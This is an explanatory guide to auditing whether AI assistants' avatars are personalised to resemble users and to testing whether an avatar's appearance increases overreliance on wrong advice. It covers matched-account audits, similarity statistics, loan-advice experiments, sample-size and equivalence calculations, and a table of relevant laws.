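An audit should start with the product's settings. The auditor records who chooses the avatar, what happens if the user chooses nothing, and which kinds of personalisation are on by default. The auditor then reads the terms of service and privacy policy, paying most attention to clauses on the user's likeness, voice recordings, use by business partners and the information the company uses for personalisation. Meta, for example, says on its help page that it uses people's age, gender and interests to personalise their interactions with AI. The page doesn't mention choosing a face, but the wording is broad enough to allow it.

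A company's terms usually permit more than the company does, and they change. *Snapchat clarifies activity tracking for personalising ads* (Naidu, 2026) records a change to Snapchat's privacy policy on April 3. Snapchat would no longer personalise advertisements using similar information from people in a user's household, only from the user's friends. Naidu works for Open Terms Archive, which tracks such changes. Snapchat's owner, Snap, also replaced its general terms of service in September 2026, so the clause about selfies in advertisements may have changed since 2024. An auditor should save a dated copy of every document before the test and check for changes afterwards.

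Next, the auditor lists everything the product collects that could reveal a user's face or voice. Companies now need very little of this data to make an avatar. Gemini has users turn their heads and read out random numbers (Sharma, 2026, *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone*). Google's video editor, Vids, can now make an avatar from a single photograph (Mehta, 2026, *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier*). Meta asks for one photograph taken in the app and accepts three more and a voice recording.

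People made these recordings to appear in their own pictures and videos. The auditor should ask the company in writing whether its assistant can use them too. The list should also include data that users don't think of as a likeness, such as a profile picture, frames from a video call and every spoken request.

The auditor notes whether each item is optional and what deleting it removes. Deleting a likeness from Meta AI deletes the photograph and voice recording, but videos that include the person stay visible until that person deletes them too. A company could also keep an embedding after deleting the photograph it came from. Meta lets users export a copy of their information, which an auditor can compare with the list.

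Features also differ by country. Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* gives a minimum age of 18 and excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Gangwar reported that the voices and expressive avatars of Muse launched only in the United States. A test in a country without the feature could find nothing.

### Setting up matched accounts

The main test compares the avatars shown to accounts that differ only in the photograph or voice recording the user supplied. If the avatars vary with the photographs, the photographs are probably the cause.

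Kaplan and colleagues show how much has to stay the same. They launched all the advertisements in an experiment at once, from one Facebook account, with the same text, budget and target audience, and ran them for 24 hours. To measure viewers' race, they targeted one copy of each advertisement at white voters in Florida and Black voters in North Carolina, and simultaneously ran a second with the states reversed. Facebook reports where people see an advertisement, so each viewer's state revealed their race, and adding the two copies' results together cancelled out differences between the states.

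In a test of an assistant, every account needs the same type of phone, app version, language, country and conversation script. Usernames should not hint at sex or ethnicity, and nobody should link the accounts to existing profiles. Participants must agree to give the company their photographs, knowing it may keep them. Real people are better than invented ones because many products require a live recording and ban fake accounts.

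Auditors can borrow methods from recent audits of recommendation systems. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 100 home internet connections in the United States and matched each account's language and time zone to its location. The researchers kept accounts logged in, because frequent logins can look suspicious, and replaced one account after a ban. An auditor should have spare participants in case accounts are banned.

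AI can also operate the accounts. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a language model plays users with assigned ages, genders, races, education levels and political views. That audit studies the effects of these differences, but they would distort the results of this test, so every account should have the same persona. The model could then hold similar conversations on every account, whereas a human participant might tire and go off script.

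Swapping photographs makes the test stronger. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a similar method to test whether language models agree with users too readily. It tests a model with no user profile, with the user's own profile and with someone else's, to see whether the effect depends on that particular user. An avatar audit can create accounts with no photograph, the participant's photograph and another participant's photograph. If the participant speaks to the avatar on all three accounts and its face changes to match the photograph, the participant's voice and phone don't explain the resemblance.

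In the language-model study, the wrong profile differed as much as possible from the right one in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. A test of avatars should instead use another person of similar age, sex and ethnicity. Otherwise a product that merely gives women female avatars could appear to copy individual faces.

### Recording the avatars and scoring similarity

The auditor records the avatar's first greeting on every account, then the same short conversation on several days. For each account, it helps to save a dozen frames of the avatar facing forward with its mouth closed, and audio of it saying the same set of sentences. Two or three participants should have duplicate accounts with identical photographs. If the duplicates get very different avatars, the product assigns faces partly at random, and the test will need more accounts.

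A face-recognition model then turns each photograph and each frame into an embedding, and the auditor averages the frames. For voices, a speaker-recognition model does the same job. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| · |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the embeddings. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If an avatar's embedding is (4, 3) and its user's is (3, 4), both have length 5 and the similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. For another user whose embedding is (5, 0), the similarity is 20/25 = 0.8, so the avatar is closer to its own user. A score that means "same person" in one model may mean very little in another, so the auditor should compare scores only within one model.

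A model used to compare avatars has to respond to the feature being compared. Xu and colleagues wanted to measure whether two product pictures had the same background. Three general-purpose image models gave same and different backgrounds average scores less than 0.05 apart, while a model the researchers had trained for the task gave them average scores 0.421 apart. A general image model could likewise respond to the blue shirts two avatars are wearing and not to their faces.

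Before testing the product, the auditor can check the face-recognition model on morphs that contain a known share of each participant's face. If the model can't match a 40% morph to the right participant, then finding no resemblance in the product's avatars is only weak evidence that there is none. Cartoon avatars need a separate check, because most face-recognition models are trained on photographs.

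Software and people can also disagree about similarity, as the study of blended voices suggested. Hyun's team measured similarity with both a computed score and listeners' own judgments, and an avatar audit should do the same. The judges should be strangers who don't know which avatar belongs to which user.

### Six matches among twenty users

Suppose 20 consenting test users have the same sex and ethnicity and are close in age. The product gives each user an avatar, and the auditor compares every avatar with all 20 users' faces, producing 400 similarity scores. An avatar counts as a match if its own user's face scores highest. If the product ignores faces, each avatar has a 1 in 20 chance of matching, so the auditor should expect about one match.

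In this invented example, six avatars match. If the 20 results were independent, the probability of six or more matches by chance would be

P(6 or more) = Σ C(20, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0003

where the sum runs from k = 6 to k = 20, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k avatars out of 20. Chance would produce a result like this about once in 3,000 audits.

But the results aren't independent, because every avatar is compared with the same 20 faces. A user with a very average face could be the closest to several avatars. If the product gives five accounts the same avatar, the same user's face is closest in all five cases, so the avatar can be closest to the account's own user in at most one of them.

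A permutation test takes account of this. The auditor keeps all 400 scores but shuffles which user each avatar belongs to, then counts the matches again. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with at least six matches) / (1 + 10,000)

Every shuffle keeps the same average-looking users and repeated avatars as the real data and randomizes only which avatar is paired with which user. If each avatar in the example is closest to a different user, about six shuffles in 10,000 will produce six or more matches, giving a p-value of about 0.0007. That is twice the binomial figure, but the conclusion is the same.

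The permutation test can also use more of the data. Counting matches ignores an avatar whose own user came a close second. The auditor could instead calculate how much more similar avatars are, on average, to their own users than to the other 19, and compare that difference with the differences after shuffling. This measure has no simple binomial formula. The auditor should choose a measure before seeing the results, since trying several and reporting the best would make a chance finding more likely.

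A small audit can easily miss a slight resemblance. With 20 users, four matches would be fairly strong evidence (binomial p = 0.016), but three would not be (p = 0.08). If a product's avatars matched their own users 30% of the time, the audit would have about an 89% chance of finding at least four matches. With a 15% match rate, that chance would be about 35%.

### What can mislead an auditor

Demographic matching is the easiest thing to mistake for resemblance. Suppose the 20 users were ten men and ten women, and the product gave everyone an avatar of their own sex. Each avatar would have about a 1 in 10 chance of matching its user, and six or more matches would happen about 1% of the time. With four demographic groups of five people, each avatar's chance would be 1 in 5, and six or more matches would happen about 20% of the time. If the users must be demographically mixed, the auditor should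 shuffle avatars only among people in the same demographic group.

Participants should describe their own age, sex and ethnicity, because software that guesses these traits makes mistakes. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) gives an example in which only 82.5% of the 15,000 people labelled as one group belonged to it. Such errors can hide a real difference between groups or make the matching that the test depends on less accurate.

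Users may also have created the resemblance themselves. Meta lets Facebook users make an avatar from a selfie, and they can use the same one on Instagram if they sync their profiles. Muse users can choose their avatars too, so a survey could find many avatars that resemble their users even if Meta never fitted a face to anyone. Test accounts should accept every default, and the auditor should check that no earlier avatar carries over from another app. If the product requires a choice, all participants should pick the same option.

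The similarity model's errors can depend on the user. If it was trained on few faces of one ethnicity, it may give users of that ethnicity similar scores and miss resemblance among them. Glasses or lighting may also affect its scores. In the Japanese study of natural resemblance, a relationship found with one face-recognition network was not significant with another. An auditor should use at least two models from different developers and report results for each group.

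Products often change during an audit. Muse gained new models, voices and moving avatars in its first two months. If the auditor tests ten accounts one week and ten the next, an update could look like an effect of the photographs. The auditor should ideally run all the accounts at the same time, note the app version in every session and repeat a few accounts at the end. Companies also show different versions to randomly chosen users. This can make avatars differ between accounts, but it shouldn't make them resemble their own users, so the test counts matches between avatars and users rather than differences between accounts.

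### Records that only the company has

Six matches would show that the avatars are related to users' faces, but not why. The auditor could find the reason in the company's log of assignments if it records which face each account received, when, and by what rule. The auditor should also ask for the list of data that the selection software uses and the goal it optimises. If photographs and embeddings made from them are not on the list, the product probably isn't copying faces directly, although it could still approximate them from users' past choices.

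Outside tests can't show why the company chose a single default face, but the results of its own comparisons would. Those records should cover both the rejected faces and the chosen one, and state what the company measured. If staff picked the face that led customers to accept the most recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were good, the company selected it for its effect on reliance.

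The company can also run a much more sensitive test than any outsider can. It could shuffle the photographs among users of the same age, sex and ethnicity, rerun the selection software without showing anyone the results, and count how many users would have received a different face. With a million accounts, this could reveal an effect far too small to detect with 20.

Some records may be unavailable even to the company. Zuckerberg has promised a more secure version of Muse in which "even Meta can't access the information in your Muse agent", according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). If that information includes the avatar and the user's replies to it, an auditor would have to get the records from users.

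Asking for these records is more informative than asking whether the company designed its avatars to resemble users, because a company could truthfully answer no if its software learned from sales data to make them similar.

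## Measuring whether appearance makes users accept wrong advice

To find out whether an avatar makes people follow bad advice, an assessor needs an experiment in which the assistant is sometimes wrong and only its appearance differs between groups. An audit for personalisation can show how a product assigns its avatars, but not how they affect users' decisions. The quiz with attractive and plain agents came closest to the experiment needed, but it had 19 participants and used still faces.

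### Two loans and four versions of one assistant

Suppose a bank has built an assistant that helps customers compare loans, and an assessor has to decide whether to approve its avatar. In a test of the avatar, each participant reads the terms of two loans and tries to choose the one that costs less over ten years. The assistant recommends one, and the participant either accepts the recommendation or chooses the other loan.

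A computer randomly assigns each participant to one of four versions of the assistant: the deployed avatar, a neutral avatar, the voice alone or text. It also decides at random whether the recommendation will be right or wrong, which makes eight groups. Each person makes one decision. These results are invented:

| Version | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 79% | 38% | 41 points |
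| Voice alone | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Neutral avatar | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Deployed avatar | 84% | 52% | 32 points |

Compared with the neutral face, the deployed face raises acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 52%, a 12-point increase in overreliance. Acceptance of right advice rises by only 4 points, so the gap between the two acceptance rates falls from 40 points to 32. This gap matters because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains, people rely on AI appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

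The text and voice versions separate the effect of the voice from the effect of having a face, and comparing the two avatars shows the effect of this particular face. In the example, nearly all of the extra overreliance comes from this face, so the bank could keep an avatar but change its face.

The neutral avatar should have a face that raters find about average in trustworthiness among the faces the bank could have used. It also needs the same voice as the deployed avatar and equally good animation, because a stiff or badly lit face would make the deployed avatar look persuasive by comparison.

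It helps to add a group who choose a loan without any assistant. Suppose 30% of them pick the more expensive loan, and wrong advice raises that share to 40% when it comes from the neutral avatar and to 52% when it comes from the deployed avatar. Wrong advice then does more than twice as much harm with the deployed avatar, raising the share by 22 percentage points instead of 10.

### Keeping everything else the same

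The assessor writes two replies for each pair of loans, one recommending the right loan and one the wrong loan, and makes them alike in length, tone and confidence. All three spoken versions use the same recording of each reply, and in the text version the words appear at the speed of the recording. If the avatar takes longer to start than the voice, the assessor delays the other versions to match. The buttons for choosing a loan appear at the same moment in every version.

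Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, used scripted advice in this way to compare a humanlike voice with a machine-like one. They set both voices to the same loudness but gave only the humanlike one audible breaths and hesitations such as "ähm". A hesitation can make a speaker sound unsure, so a strict test of appearance would include hesitations in both recordings or neither.

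The wrong replies should contain mistakes that the assistant makes in practice, such as leaving out a fee or confusing a low monthly payment with a low total cost. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) imitated natural errors with planted misinformation, controlling its content and position. Asking a live model to argue for a wrong answer is riskier, because participants may reject the advice for its bad argument, whatever face presents it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used this method and found that some false positions were hard to defend coherently.

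The test should treat an avatar's expressions differently from its words. If the bank's software would make the avatar look doubtful while giving a particular reply, the test should include that look. If such looks help warn users of errors, the gap between how often users accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice will widen.

When participants make several decisions, every version must be right equally often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI. They chose cars so that the AI was right on three out of four, both when its separate analyses of the photographs and the specifications agreed and when they conflicted, so participants could not use agreement to tell whether the advice was right. In the loan test, the AI likewise needs to be right equally often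 on easy and hard questions, or on large and small loans.

### Payment, preregistration and debriefing

Participants should earn a bonus for choosing the cheaper loan. Someone who earns the same either way may click "accept" to finish sooner, which raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI and found 41 that mentioned only a base payment. Mishra and colleagues also paid a fixed amount, £2.50.

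Participants who receive wrong advice are less likely to earn the bonus, through no fault of their own. Researchers can make this fair by paying everyone the full bonus after the experiment, without announcing it beforehand.

Before collecting data, the assessor publishes a plan that names one main outcome, the difference between the deployed and neutral avatars in how often users accept wrong advice. The plan also fixes the number of participants, the reasons for excluding any of them, the analysis and the largest difference the assessor will tolerate. Four versions and two kinds of advice allow dozens of comparisons, so an assessor who chose one after seeing the results could make almost any avatar look safe or dangerous.

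The assessor should exclude participants only for things that happen before they meet the assistant, such as failing a simple attention question. Jones and colleagues hid three easy questions among 30 hard ones and excluded anyone who missed an easy one. If the deployed face made people decide quickly, excluding those who decided very quickly after hearing the advice would remove the people the face had affected.

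The consent form should warn participants that the experiment involves some deception, as the form used by Jones and colleagues did. At the end, the assessor tells participants which advice was wrong, gives them the right answer and explains the mistake. Otherwise, someone could leave believing that a low monthly payment means a cheap loan.

### Why the assistant has to be wrong sometimes

A test in which the bank's assistant gave only right advice would not show that the deployed avatar had made customers more likely to accept wrong advice. The avatar would look like an improvement because acceptance would rise from 80% to 84%, and accepting more good advice may well help customers.

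Counting how many decisions are correct overall doesn't solve the problem. With two loans, a participant chooses correctly by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. If a is the share of recommendations that are right, R is the acceptance rate for right advice and W is the acceptance rate for wrong advice, then

share of correct decisions = a · R + (1 − a) · (1 − W)

Suppose the assistant is right 75% of the time. With the neutral face, the share of correct decisions is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 75%. With the deployed face, it is 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.48, which is also 75%, even though the deployed face has increased overreliance by 12 percentage points.

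The result also depends on the assistant's accuracy, as in the earlier example with 100 questions. The deployed face would raise correct decisions from 78% to 80.4% if the assistant were right 90% of the time, but lower them from 70% to 66% if it were right half the time. A company could therefore get a flattering result by testing its avatar on questions the assistant usually gets right.

The used-car experiment, which showed no faces, found a similar pattern. Some participants saw the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications as well as its overall verdict. They accepted more of the right advice than the other participants (74.7% versus 69.8%), but also more of the wrong advice (64.2% versus 58.1%). Because the AI was usually right, accepting more of its advice raised the share of correct decisions by about two percentage points, though this difference was not statistically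 significant. Mishra and colleagues concluded that the extra information persuaded people without helping them spot errors.

The gap can shrink even when people judge the advice as well as before, because acceptance rates that are already high have less room to rise. In the loan example, the deployed face multiplies the odds of accepting wrong advice by 1.625. If it multiplied the odds of accepting right advice by the same amount, that acceptance rate would rise from 80% to 86.7%, and the gap would still fall to 34.7 points. A greater general willingness to say yes could therefore account for about five of the eight points by which the gap shrinks. Customers who accept wrong advice lose money whatever the cause, so acceptance of wrong advice should be the main outcome and the gap a secondary one.

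### How many people the test needs

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a standard formula for comparing two percentages:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the acceptance rates the assessor expects. The number 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the faces had the same effect, the test would produce a false positive one time in 20. The number 0.84 sets the test's power, which is the chance of detecting the expected difference if it exists, at 80%.

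The part in square brackets measures the chance variation in people's answers, which is largest when both rates are near 50%. The denominator is the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

For 40% and 52%, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2496) / 0.12² ≈ 267

For each avatar, the test therefore needs about 267 people who receive wrong advice. *Statistical primer* uses a slightly different formula, which gives 270. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would require about 1,529 people in each group.

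Detecting the change in the gap is harder because it combines four uncertain percentages: acceptance of right and wrong advice with each face. The chance variation in all four adds up:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1344 + 0.24 + 0.2496) / 0.08² ≈ 961

Detecting the interaction takes 961 people in each of four groups, or 3,844 in total, compared with 534 for the effect on wrong advice alone. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why interactions need larger samples. In a balanced experiment, an interaction, which is a change in a difference, has twice the standard error of a simple difference. If it is also half as large, detecting it takes 16 times as many people.

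If a test with 267 people in each of the four groups produced exactly the percentages in the example, the rise in acceptance of wrong advice would be statistically significant (p = 0.005) and the rise for right advice would not be (p = 0.23). An assessor could easily make the mistake of concluding from these two results that the face affects only wrong advice. That conclusion depends on the difference between the two rises, which would not be significant (p = 0.14).

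Asking each person for several decisions reduces the number of people needed, though by less than it might seem. Some people accept nearly everything and others almost nothing, so four answers from one person tell the assessor less than one answer each from four people. Naqvi and colleagues describe a correction for experiments on groups such as school classes, and it also works when the "group" is one person's answers:

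design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ICC

Here m is the number of answers per person, and ICC is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If everyone receives four wrong recommendations and the ICC is 0.2, the design effect is 1.6. The test then needs 267 × 1.6 = 427 answers, or about 107 people, in each group. An assessor who treated the answers as independent would recruit only 67 people per group.

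The expected difference shouldn't come from a small pilot, because with 20 people per group, chance alone could produce almost any difference. Naqvi and colleagues also warn that published effects tend to be too large, since significant results are more likely to be published. They recommend planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

### Showing that a difference is negligible

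A bank that wants its avatar approved might run a small test, find no significant difference and declare the avatar safe. Suppose 100 people in each group receive wrong advice, and 40% accept it from the neutral face and 44% from the deployed one. The difference is not significant (p = 0.57), but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to 18 points, so the result is compatible with the 12-point rise that worries the assessor. The smaller the test, the more likely a harmful avatar is to pass in this way.

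Published experiments have the same weakness. In the study by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, 81 people diagnosed made-up patients and then heard an AI agree or disagree with them. They changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Participants rated the humanlike voice as more trustworthy, but it had no detectable effect on how strongly the AI's verdict influenced their choices. That estimate was very imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.34 to 39. The researchers also didn't score diagnoses as correct or incorrect, so the experiment couldn't measure overreliance.

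*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that adding photographs, names and a conversational style to a panel of three AI advisers had no significant effect on reliance in any of three tasks. But only about 30 people did each task with the humanlike advisers. In one task, people switched to the humanlike panel's answer 52% of the time, compared with 45% for the plain panel. If the comparison group was about as large, the margin of error on that seven-point difference is roughly 13 points.

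An equivalence test deals with this problem by requiring evidence that the true difference is smaller than a limit the assessor sets in advance, such as 5 points in either direction. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes the usual method, which is two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a rise of 5 points or more, and the other does the same for a fall. If both are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

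If both faces really have an acceptance rate of p for wrong advice, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · 2p(1 − p) / limit²

With p = 0.40 and a limit of 5 points, each group needs about 1,645 people. If the assessor only needs to rule out a rise, one test is enough and each group needs about 1,190. A true difference of 2 points would be harmless under this limit, but showing this would take about 3,300 people in each group because the difference is closer to the limit.

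Showing that the bank's avatar is harmless takes about six times as many people as detecting a 12-point effect. An assessor who recruits only enough people to detect harm will often be unable to reach a conclusion if the avatar is harmless.

### Passing or failing an avatar

The limit should depend on how much harm mistakes cause. Suppose the bank's assistant makes a million recommendations a month and 2% of them are wrong. If customers behave as they did in the test, a 5-point rise in overreliance would lead 1,000 more customers to choose the more expensive loan each month, and a 12-point rise would lead 2,400 more to do so. A limit of 5 points might be reasonable for small loans but far too high for an assistant that advises people about chest pain.

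With 1,650 people per group receiving wrong advice, a 5-point limit and 40% acceptance with the neutral face, the verdict follows from the 90% confidence interval:

| Observed rise in acceptance of wrong advice | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −1.8 to 3.8 | Pass: the whole interval is within the limit |
| 4 points | 1.2 to 6.8 | Undecided: the true rise could be above or below the limit |
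| 12 points | 9.2 to 14.8 | Fail: the whole interval is above the limit |

An avatar with an inconclusive result has not passed. The bank can change the face or test more people, but the plan has to specify beforehand how often the assessor may look at the results and add participants. An assessor who keeps adding participants until the interval falls inside the limit will eventually pass some avatars that should fail.

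An avatar should also fail if it makes people reject too much correct advice. A cold or untrustworthy-looking face could lower acceptance of correct advice from 80% to 65%, and the customers who rejected that advice would lose money too. The assessor can apply the same 5-point limit to this drop.

Some avatars might raise acceptance of right advice much more than acceptance of wrong advice. Suppose acceptance rose from 80% to 90% for right advice and from 40% to 46% for wrong advice. If the assistant was right 75% of the time, customers' rate of correct decisions would rise by 6 percentage points, but the avatar would probably still exceed the limit for wrong advice. The assessor has to decide before the test whether such a benefit can make up for the extra overreliance. This is easier to justify for loans than for medical advice, where the harm from one wrong decision can far outweigh the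 benefit of several good ones.

Ratings of trustworthiness shouldn't count towards passing or failing, since they didn't match people's choices in either Röthlingshöfer's study or the packaging experiment.

### More faces and voices

Like a rating study, the test needs more than one comparison face. Wells and Windschitl point out in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that an experiment with too few examples may not measure what its designers think it does. For example, if the only neutral avatar has an odd stare, the test measures the effect of removing the stare.

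In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that five to ten well-chosen examples are often enough, as long as researchers look at the result for each one, because an average can hide opposite effects. In one study that Simonsohn reanalysed, people chose Black partners for a task about equally often in open and closed postures. But they chose one partner 47% of the time in the closed posture and only 13% of the time in the open one.

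The bank could use eight neutral faces. If 1,645 people receive wrong advice from these faces, about 206 will see each one, and the margin of error on each face's acceptance rate will be about 7 percentage points. Plotting the eight rates beside the deployed avatar's 52% would show whether the avatar is more persuasive than all eight faces or only a few unusually unpersuasive ones. With 267 people in total, the margin would be about 17 points, and the plot would show mostly noise.

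If customers can choose among many avatars, as Muse users can, or among many voices, the assessor has to test a sample of those as well. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, note that most sample-size formulas don't cover experiments that sample both people and materials. The assessor can instead simulate the experiment a few thousand times, with plausible differences between faces, questions and people, and count how often the result is correct.

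### Repeated sessions

A customer who uses the assistant every month might learn when to ignore it, but probably only if they find out when it was wrong. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people had five text conversations with an AI about science, logic and probability questions. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, they ended up following the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

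Loan customers may never learn what their choices cost, so the repeated test should give this feedback to only one group of participants. Each session has to include some wrong advice, and the debriefing has to wait until the last session. If the 12-point effect shrinks with feedback and persists without it, the bank could reduce the harm by giving customers the same feedback.

People who dislike an avatar may stop coming back. Those who remain will tend to be people who trust it, so acceptance will seem to rise over time even if nobody has changed their mind. The assessor should report how many people left each group and, to measure how individuals change, compare only people who completed all the sessions. That comparison can still mislead if many more people left one group than the other because of the face they saw.

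### People who may be more easily swayed

An avatar can pass a test of its average effect and still harm a minority of users. Suppose the deployed face raises acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points among the one in ten customers who are over 75, and has no effect on anyone else. The average rise would be 2 points. With 1,650 people per group, the 90% interval would run from −0.8 to 4.8, and the avatar would pass.

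Analysing the test's older participants separately would give too imprecise a result, because each group would have only about 165 of them and the 90% interval would extend about 9 points on either side. To approve the avatar for older customers, the assessor has to recruit enough of them for a separate test. Röthlingshöfer's study provides little evidence about the people who most often need medical advice, because 85% of its participants were under 35.

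The groups to test depend on the product. A bank might recruit older people and people in debt, while the maker of a health assistant might recruit people with a long-term illness. Researchers should ask about invented cases rather than participants' own loans or symptoms, so that nobody acts on the wrong advice, and should debrief participants before they leave.

### Testing a disclosure

The bank might offer to keep the face and add a notice saying that the face is generated by software and doesn't indicate how accurate the advice is. To test the notice, the assessor shows it to a random half of the participants who see each avatar. If the notice works, the deployed face should increase acceptance of wrong advice less among participants who saw the notice than among those who didn't.

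Testing whether the notice reduces the effect of appearance also means measuring a change in a difference, so it needs a large sample. If the notice removed the 12-point effect completely, the assessor would need about 528 people in each of the four groups that receive wrong advice. If it only halved the effect, the assessor would need about 2,130 in each group.

Participants also have to notice the disclosure and believe it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), only 64% of people advised by a human believed their adviser was human. After the loan decision, the assessor can ask participants what the disclosure said and whether they believed it. The main analysis should still include everyone, because real customers will overlook the disclosure too, and participants who read it may be more careful than those who don't.

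### Deskmate and tests with a live assistant

Recorded replies keep the words constant, but they leave out follow-up questions, interruptions and the rest of a live conversation. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes Deskmate, a program that allows a more realistic test by adding an avatar to a commercial voice assistant without changing the assistant. In October 2026, Hamada and Gu used it with the voice modes of ChatGPT and Grok.

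Deskmate captures the sound that the assistant plays in a browser tab. Many times a second, it measures how loud the sound is and how suddenly it changes, and converts these measurements into seven values, including how far the mouth is open and the facial expression. Any of three avatars, drawn in 3D, in 2D or with simple web graphics, can then display those values. The program doesn't analyse the words, so the avatar may look happy or concerned regardless of what the assistant is saying. Users therefore can't tell from an expression that looks doubtful whether the advice is wrong.

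In an online experiment, Deskmate's server assigns each participant at random to one of the conditions with the fewest people so far. A study could compare no avatar, a still avatar, and one that moves its mouth with the voice. The avatar appears only during the conversation, so everyone answers the questionnaires on the same screen. Hamada and Gu have not yet run a study with users, and nobody knows what effect these avatars have.

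Because the assistant composes its replies live, changing its face can change the conversation. People might ask a friendly avatar vaguer questions and get worse answers. Deskmate measures the avatar's total effect, including any effect of those different answers. To isolate the effect of the face, an experimenter would have to keep the replies the same, as in the loan test.

Because an assessor can't plant errors in a commercial assistant, the safer way to measure overreliance is to give everyone the same task and compare how many people in each whole group end up with the wrong loan. Comparing how often people accept the mistakes the assistant happens to make with each avatar could mislead. If the avatar affects which questions people ask, the participants who receive wrong answers may differ between the groups, and the comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. To find out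 why people ended up with the wrong loan, the assessor would also have to ask participants for their logs from the commercial service, since Deskmate doesn't record what was said.

A sensible plan is to run the recorded test first, then use a tool such as Deskmate to find out whether the effect persists in real conversations. Participants in the second test will have different subscriptions, voice settings and stored memories. Random assignment stops these differences from favouring one avatar, but they add noise, so the live test will probably need more people. As in an audit, all the conditions should run at the same time in case the company updates the assistant.

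### Mistakes that show up in the data

The choice of questions can invalidate a test of appearance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately used questions that fewer than half of people could answer. When the AI gave no explanation or sources, participants agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers but only 67.2% of its right ones, because the wrong answers sounded more plausible. A similar result with the text version of the loan test would mean that the questions were misleading, and the assessor would have to replace them before testing any avatar.

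Other mistakes also leave signs that an assessor can look for:

| Mistake | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Questions are too easy or too hard | Acceptance is close to 0% or 100% in every version, so no face can change it much |
| Participants don't pay attention | Right and wrong advice have nearly the same acceptance rate even in text, and many people answer within a few seconds |
| The wrong replies are badly written | People reject them in every version and mention the poor reasoning in their comments |
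| The avatar loads slowly or freezes | More people leave the avatar groups than the voice or text groups, and the effect disappears among those with no delay |
| The neutral face is unusual | The effect is large against one neutral face and small against the others |
| Participants guess the purpose | Many mention the face when asked what the study was about, and they behave differently from those who don't |
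| Repeated answers are counted as separate people | The result is significant across all answers but not when each person has one average score |
| The comparison group comes from an earlier study | The groups differ in age, recruitment date or experience with AI before they meet the assistant |

To avoid treating each answer as if it came from a different person, Mishra and colleagues reduced each participant's 16 decisions to one score and repeated the main comparisons. The estimates were similar. The assessor of the bank's avatar can do the same in a few minutes. Some signs in the table are ambiguous. For example, people who experience no delay may have better computers and more money. If one of the signs appears, fixing the cause and running the test again is better than correcting the numbers afterwards.

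## Deciding whether personalised appearance should be limited

Even if an audit shows that a product copies its users' faces and an experiment shows that its avatar makes people follow bad advice, that does not settle whether the company should have to stop. The law gives part of the answer, but none of the rules below was written for avatars that resemble their users, so each would apply only indirectly.

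### The law in December 2026

The table shows how each rule would apply to an avatar into which a company has secretly blended some of the user's own features.

| Rule | Status | Would it reach the avatar? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (manipulation) | In force since February 2025 | Only with proof of distorted decisions and likely significant harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (disclosure) | In force since August 2026 | Probably not |
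| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force since 2018 | It covers the use of the photograph or recording, but not resemblance as such |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | In force since 2008 | Yes, if the company scanned a face or voice without written consent, but many banks are exempt |
| California's companion-chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | No |
| China's rules on humanlike AI services | In force since July 2026 | Only if the service offers ongoing emotional interaction |
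| China's top-court guidelines on AI disputes | Issued in September 2026 | Probably not, because the copy has to be recognisable |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Probably, if it becomes law |

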